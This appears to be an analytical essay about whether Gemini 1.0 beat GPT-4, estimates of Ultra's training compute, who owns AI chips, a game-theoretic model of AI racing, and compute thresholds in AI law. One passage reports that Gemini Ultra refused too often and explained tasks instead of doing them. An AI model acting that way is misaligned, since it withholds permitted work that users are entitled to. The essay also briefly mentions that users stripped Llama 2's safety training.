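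Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 1.0* (2023), estimated the overall improvement by averaging the text benchmarks for which GPT-3.5 also had a score. The averages were 61 for GPT-3.5, 79.05 for GPT-4 and 80.1 for Ultra. Ultra's lead over GPT-4 was about 6 per cent of the gap between the two OpenAI models, so he rated Ultra at "4.03 GPTs", or perhaps 4.1 because gains are harder near the top. Averaging unrelated tests is crude, but it is fairer than counting records, which treats a lead of 0.3 points the same as a lead of 7.

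### The demonstration video

Google also published a video of Gemini, made by giving the model still images and written prompts, then editing the results to look like a live conversation. In the video, Gemini appeared to watch a person drawing and handling objects, and to reply aloud. A blog post for developers described the prompts, some of which included worked examples.

Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice-president in charge of Bard, defended the video as "completely real" and said that Google had shortened parts of it (Robison 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). The answers may well have been the model's own, but the main problem was that viewers believed Gemini could follow live video and speech, which Google hadn't demonstrated. Mowshowitz updated his post to call the video fake and wrote "Shame on Google on several levels". Google later removed the video from public listings, though people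 with the link could still watch it.

### Was Gemini better than GPT-4?

Mowshowitz judged Gemini Pro, the version people could use in 2023, "clearly behind GPT-4". He expected GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newer version, to still top the leaderboards for text after Ultra came out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of large language models, also relied on Google's published results. In *Hot take on Google's Gemini and GPT-4*, he concluded that Gemini had matched or slightly exceeded GPT-4 by many measures but hadn't "blown it away". He wondered if the technology was close to a plateau, since Google had won by so little despite its resources.

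Marcus described the results accurately, but progress didn't plateau. One company's narrow win over a model released nine months earlier was weak evidence of a general limit, and later models far outperformed both.

People who used Ultra in early 2024 reviewed it somewhat more favorably. In *AI #50* (2024), Mowshowitz wrote that the underlying model seemed better than GPT-4, especially for code and explanations, and that it had become his default for most queries. He complained that it refused too much, often explained how to do a task instead of doing it, and would hardly ever estimate a probability. He wasn't sure whether he would keep Gemini or ChatGPT if he had to choose. After a month of informal testing, Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, called Gemini "clearly a GPT-4 class model" in *Google's Gemini Advanced*.

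In the comments on Bouchard's *Google DeepMind releases Gemini* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one user cited Mowshowitz's *AI #27* as an example of AI risk writers being too confident in Gemini. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt first defended Mowshowitz, then looked again and decided that he "seems pretty wrong here". Greenblatt thought Manifold had done better. Its market on whether Gemini would beat GPT-4 had fallen from about 80 per cent to 60 after the launch, a reasonable response to such a close result.

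Even the settled markets don't clearly show whether the forecast was right. The creator of one Manifold question on text performance resolved it yes by comparing two later models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another user had suggested judging it on Google's December 2023 results, then conceded that the dispute over prompting made those debatable. The forecast was wrong if "on release" meant December 2023, but probably right by a small margin if it meant Ultra's release in February 2024. Even then, "substantially superior" was too strong.

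### How much compute Gemini Ultra used

Google never published Ultra's training compute. The Gemini Team disclosed that they had used a large number of fourth-generation TPUs in several data centres, in groups of 4,096 called SuperPods, but didn't say how many they used in total or how long the training run lasted. They reported that the system spent 97 per cent of its running time on useful new work, up from 85 per cent, because it could recover quickly from hardware failures. Outsiders still have to guess what share of their peak speed the chips achieved, which is a separate measure.

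Outside reports supply two possible chip counts. One, attributed to SemiAnalysis, is 14 SuperPods, or about 57,000 chips. The other, from The Information, is that Google had gathered 77,000 for the project. Each chip can perform 275 trillion FLOP per second at most. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the smaller number gives:

57,344 × 2.75 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

6.3 × 10¹⁸ × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP per month

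The larger number gives about 2.2 × 10²⁵ per month. The total then depends on how long Google trained the model, with multiples of GPT-4's estimated compute in brackets:

| Training time | 57,000 chips | 77,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 × 10²⁵ (2.3 times) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (3.1 times) |
| 4 months | 6.5 × 10²⁵ (3.1 times) | 8.8 × 10²⁵ (4.2 times) |
| 5 months | 8.2 × 10²⁵ (3.9 times) | 1.1 × 10²⁶ (5.2 times) |
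| 6 months | 9.8 × 10²⁵ (4.7 times) | 1.3 × 10²⁶ (6.3 times) |

Epoch AI estimates that Ultra's training took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2.4 times as much as GPT-4's. The estimate combines hardware clues of this kind with an inference from Ultra's benchmark scores, and Epoch AI labels it low-precision. An independent estimate from the same clues came to 8 × 10²⁵, or 3.8 times GPT-4. A June 2024 SemiAnalysis chart put Ultra at about 7 × 10²⁵, or 3.3 times GPT-4, which is below SemiAnalysis's own forecast.

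These numbers don't rule out the fivefold forecast. When Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores for models whose compute was known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size in either direction would put Ultra anywhere from 1.1 to 5.2 times GPT-4's compute, and the GPT-4 figure is itself an estimate. But to reach five times, Google would have needed either the higher chip count and almost five months of training, or more than 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed. The forecast was probably too high, though it had the right order of magnitude.

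Even by the lowest of these estimates, Google used more than twice GPT-4's compute for a small gain on text. Some of that compute went into training on images, audio and video, where Ultra's lead was clearer.

### The forecast for 2024

Twenty times GPT-4's compute would be 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There is no good evidence that Google trained a model of that size by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates, from benchmarks alone, that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released early that year, used only 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It gives no specific figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, released in February 2025, and judges only that the model probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training methods had improved by then, so an estimate based on the model's benchmark scores would overstate its compute. The forecast therefore remains unconfirmed.

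Another company did reach the level soon afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 22 times as much as GPT-4, and considers this one of its more precise estimates. SemiAnalysis was therefore about right on when a model of this size would be possible, but it had expected Google to build it.

Training compute otherwise grew more slowly in 2024 than Mowshowitz had assumed. Among that year's models with an Epoch AI figure, the largest were GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither exceeded the estimate for Gemini Ultra, which was a year old by December. Developers were releasing models that cost less to run, and OpenAI's o1 used extra computation while answering questions. "That's it?" was a fair reaction given the trend up to 2023, but released models then fell well behind that trend for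 more than a year.

### Google's standing since

Google took almost two years to get the clear lead that people had expected of the first Gemini. Kan and colleagues described Gemini 3 Pro as arguably the best model in the world in November 2025, and wrote that it forced Altman to declare a "code red" at OpenAI. According to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*, traders on the betting site Kalshi broadly agreed on ChatGPT when the market on the best model of 2025 opened, but by the end of that year they favoured Google to win in 2026.

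That forecast soon looked bad. By August 2026, Kan and colleagues ranked Gemini eighth or ninth, behind several Chinese open models. They called Gemini 3.5 Flash "a total flop" and reported that Google had quietly cancelled 3.5 Pro. One of those colleagues was Patel, who had argued in 2023 that TPUs would put Google far ahead. They blamed a slow and timid company culture, the loss of top researchers, and Google's decision to sell so many of its chips. They estimated that more than a fifth of the TPUs shipped between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic, one of Gemini's main competitors.

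They put Google's chance of ever having the best model again at basically zero, and didn't expect Gemini 4 to change that. Their low opinion of the unreleased 3.5 Pro rested partly on industry gossip, and the verdict was too harsh. Google released Gemini 4 that autumn, and as of December 2026 it is one of the strongest public models, along with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, but it hasn't taken first place. Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index in November, with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. An OpenAI model held the previous record of 169.

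## Racing and regulation when few firms hold the compute

*AI #27* includes several comments on regulation that bear on what happens when a few firms hold most of the world's AI chips, but it offers no worked-out theory. Mowshowitz told readers who wanted to influence AI policy to get ready, because Gemini, faster chip shipments and the British government's AI safety summit were coming within months. He also worried that a rushed GPT-5 would show OpenAI dropping its safety checks, but no such release came.

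The summit took place at Bletchley Park in early November 2023, five weeks before Google announced Gemini. Google delayed releasing Ultra by two months, partly for safety checks. This is some evidence against the fear that competition would make companies drop such checks, though outsiders couldn't judge how thorough Google's were.

### The case for and against a small group

Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate's majority leader, had planned a closed-door AI forum for 13 September. The expected guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. One critic on X compared the forum to discussing green energy only with the heads of oil companies. Mowshowitz replied that governments should hold such meetings, provided they also held others. He thought company heads could speak frankly in private, and might even agree on safer procedures when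 doing so would otherwise be illegal collaboration. He noticed that Huang ran a chip company, not an AI developer, and wondered if chip controls or tracking might be coming.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, called for much more than tracking in a post that Mowshowitz quoted. He wanted governments to move all AI chips into internationally monitored data centres before many more companies learned to make the chips. He would have preferred to shut down the most advanced AI work, but thought governments should at least build the means to do so.

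Yudkowsky's plan depends on a few firms holding most of the compute. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which are much easier to find than an algorithm on someone's laptop. It is also easier to get a small group to agree. In May 2024, 20 leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

But the companies in such a group also have more influence over the rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, found the Seoul commitments among the least demanding of the nine frameworks it examined. The strictest US state bills failed, while milder ones that resembled what companies already did became law. Legislators may have learned from the industry's expertise, or they may have given in to its lobbying. Mowshowitz thought regulatory capture could turn out well or badly, and said he cared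 more about what was good for the world than for particular companies.

### A model of the race

There is also a formal argument that fewer competitors make a race safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

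A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss are equal when:

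*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety.

The paper has separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2, meaning the range of capability is twice the most a team can gain by dropping all precautions.

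| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Adding teams reduces the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

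When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Two evenly matched firms would therefore take almost no precautions, while a firm far ahead of many rivals could be careful. The gaps between the GPU-rich firms therefore matter as well as their number. The result also suggests that publishing rivals' chip counts, as SemiAnalysis did, could make a race more dangerous. But governments need those counts to monitor the companies, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

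The model rests on strong assumptions: there is one race with one winner, every precaution slows a team down, all teams feel the same enmity, and there is no regulator. In practice, developers release new AI models every few months, and no release so far has ended the competition. Readers in a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, objected that teams might need some safety to build an AI that works at all, and one suggested adding a government regulator. Training on human feedback supports the objection about safety, because the same method that teaches an AI model to follow instructions also gives it values, as the commentator Roon pointed out in a post that Mowshowitz quoted.

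The percentages are therefore only illustrations. The paper is more useful for showing that the number of teams and the hostility between them are separate causes of risk. It recommends merging teams, but Google combined its two AI groups in 2023 to compete harder with OpenAI.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest owners of data centres, held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to roughly five million H100s. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad.

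Epoch AI gets these figures by estimating how many chips each manufacturer has sold, then dividing them among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own research on large data centres. It converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The share of peak speed that chips achieve varies by task, so comparisons between Google's chips and Nvidia's are rough.

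The companies that own the chips often aren't the ones training frontier models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power. Google owns an enormous amount, but rents much of it to other companies and uses more for things like recommendation systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore gives separate estimates of what five leading developers were using in December 2025, for research, training and running their models:

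| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The intervals come from a Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values, makes thousands of random draws from those ranges and reports the middle 90 per cent of the results. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges that choosing the ranges involves some guesswork.

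OpenAI's figure has firmer support than DeepMind's because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI can convert that into a number of chips by assuming which ones OpenAI uses. For DeepMind, Epoch AI has to guess how Google divides its chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, but that half includes running Gemini for business customers.

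If the medians are right, DeepMind was using about a third of the computing power Google owned, and slightly less than OpenAI was using. Patel and Nishball were right that Google would be the largest owner of AI chips, but wrong to treat that as a measure of what Gemini's developers would have. OpenAI and DeepMind were also using nearly equal amounts of computing power, which is the most dangerous arrangement in the racing model when rivals know each other's strength.

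The five developers together probably didn't use most of the world's AI computing power. The median estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then. If installation took three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers' share was 38 per cent. If it took six months, their share was about half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the share was probably below half but is likely to rise, because OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding faster than the industry. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent one of its main data centres to Anthropic, a direct competitor.

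A regulator could reach most large training runs through the five big owners and a few specialist cloud companies. These companies know who is renting their chips, though not necessarily what a customer is training. But owning the chips also gives them power over competitors that rent from them. Google, for example, is one of Anthropic's main suppliers and could in principle refuse to sell it more capacity.

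Tracking the chips has proved hard. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of Congress questioned Huang in December 2026 about Nvidia chips diverted to China through Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known about the diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on his earlier claim to have counted every chip that Nvidia shipped to China. Epoch AI cites an estimate of over 100,000 smuggled chips in 2024. That is enough to train a frontier model, but it doesn't change the overall balance, because the largest American companies own millions of chips.

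### Open weights

Controlling chips works only until a developer releases the trained model. In August 2023, Mowshowitz passed on a conversation that someone had overheard at a Meta social event. An employee reportedly said that Meta had the compute to train Llama 3 and Llama 4, and that it would release Llama 3 openly even if it was as good as GPT-4. Another attendee disputed the tone of this account but not its substance.

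The rumour was largely correct. In July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI estimates took almost twice as much compute to train as GPT-4. Meta later openly released Llama 4 models.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so anyone with modest hardware can run a model that only a GPU-rich company could have trained. Mowshowitz added that users had removed Llama 2's safety training within days, and that nobody had proposed a way to prevent this. Ian Hogarth, who led the British government's AI taskforce, quoted someone who called open release "irreversible proliferation".

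Mowshowitz would gladly have accepted an open model as good as GPT-4, which he didn't think would be a catastrophe, in exchange for an enforced ban on releasing anything stronger. He worried that each release would build support for the next, until someone released a truly dangerous model. Chip controls can still slow down an open developer's next model, as DeepSeek's complaints about export bans suggest, but they can't withdraw models that have already been released.

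### Compute thresholds in law

Governments have mostly used training compute to decide which developers to regulate. On 30 October 2023, two months after *AI #27*, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of its safety tests. The order also covered computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at the speed assumed earlier.

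With Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the SemiAnalysis forecast for Gemini works out at:

5 × 2.1 × 10²⁵ = 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A model of that size would have barely crossed the threshold. If GPT-4 took even 5 per cent less compute than Epoch AI estimates, a model using five times as much would have fallen short. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10²⁵, is only half the threshold.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | 5 times GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra (estimate) | Status in December 2026 |
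|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | 10²⁶ | Just above | Below | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Above | Above | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Just above | Below | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | 10²⁶ | Just above | Below | Revised, not law |

The 10²⁶-operation threshold in President Biden's executive order may never have applied to a publicly released model. The first model above it in the dataset for Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was Grok 3, released a month after President Trump revoked the order.

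The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk", and the developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold. The EU can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. The final law permits open-source models, and it exempts those that don't pose systemic risk from some of the paperwork. In *AI #27*, Mowshowitz had warned that the draft would in effect ban open-source models.

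California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

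Congress hasn't passed an equivalent. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills as of 4 December 2026, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, or the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs could presumably include chips, which would make this bill the closest of the three to what Yudkowsky wanted. Most of it would take 18 months to take effect.

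The third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, shows how legislators have begun to combine compute with other tests. Under the July version, any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to publish reports on it (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have needed continuous outside assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, estimates that about five companies are in this top group. It also argues in favor of setting no minimum revenue for the basic duties, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could otherwise have trained frontier models without any obligations.

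Meanwhile the Trump administration has taken control of some releases without a new law. In June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it widely. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's unpublished "voluntary" framework is really compulsory. The think tank is a longstanding opponent of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its argument. The government could easily pressure the industry because only a few companies mattered, which would also make it easy for a president to favour one of them.

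### The argument over thresholds

Critics of compute thresholds argue that compute is a poor measure of danger and gets worse every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. The open model Kimi K2.5, for example, far outperforms GPT-4, but its estimated training compute is below even the European threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds.

Developers also improve models after the main stage of training and let them use more computation when answering questions. SB 53 and the July FRONTIER bill count later training, which partly addresses this criticism. But neither counts the computation used to answer questions, so two models with the same training total can differ greatly in what they can do.

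Supporters reply that a threshold only has to identify which developers should do safety tests, and the tests can then measure the danger. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to test, and because a high threshold spares almost every small company. Governments can also add other criteria, as the EU has done. This is a good defence of thresholds as a first filter, but only if someone keeps them up to date.

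It is less obvious which way the thresholds should move. In *AI #27*, Mowshowitz quoted an exchange on this between the AI researcher Nora Belrose and Gary Marcus. Belrose opposed any threshold based on absolute capability and wanted one set as a fraction of the best current systems. She complained that the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, had proposed limits that would already cover the smallest Llama 2 model. By the usual formula, that model took about 8 × 10²² FLOP to train, less than a thousandth of Biden's threshold.

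Marcus objected that Belrose's rule would let governments deregulate increasingly harmful systems simply because someone had invented worse ones. Belrose answered that harm depends on relative power, since people can use AI to defend against AI, for example by detecting fake news or designing vaccines against engineered diseases. Marcus thought this was possible in principle but doubted that any near-term technology could do it well, and pointed to the mediocre record of spam and malware filters. Mowshowitz agreed that attackers usually have the advantage. He noted that vaccinating a population in advance costs far more than the cheapest attack that would still get through.

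The two positions lead to very different thresholds. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold each year, an estimate SemiAnalysis cited in its work on DeepSeek, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold each year, the trend in Epoch AI's projections. After three years, a government that started with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to lower it to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ to keep covering the same abilities, or raise it to about 10²⁸ to keep covering only models near the frontier.

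Marcus's argument is stronger for dangers such as biological weapons, where a model doesn't become harmless just because a better one exists. But a threshold that keeps falling would eventually cover hundreds of models and many small developers. Even if the threshold stays at 10²⁶, Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The July FRONTIER bill was closer to Belrose's position, since it let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it.
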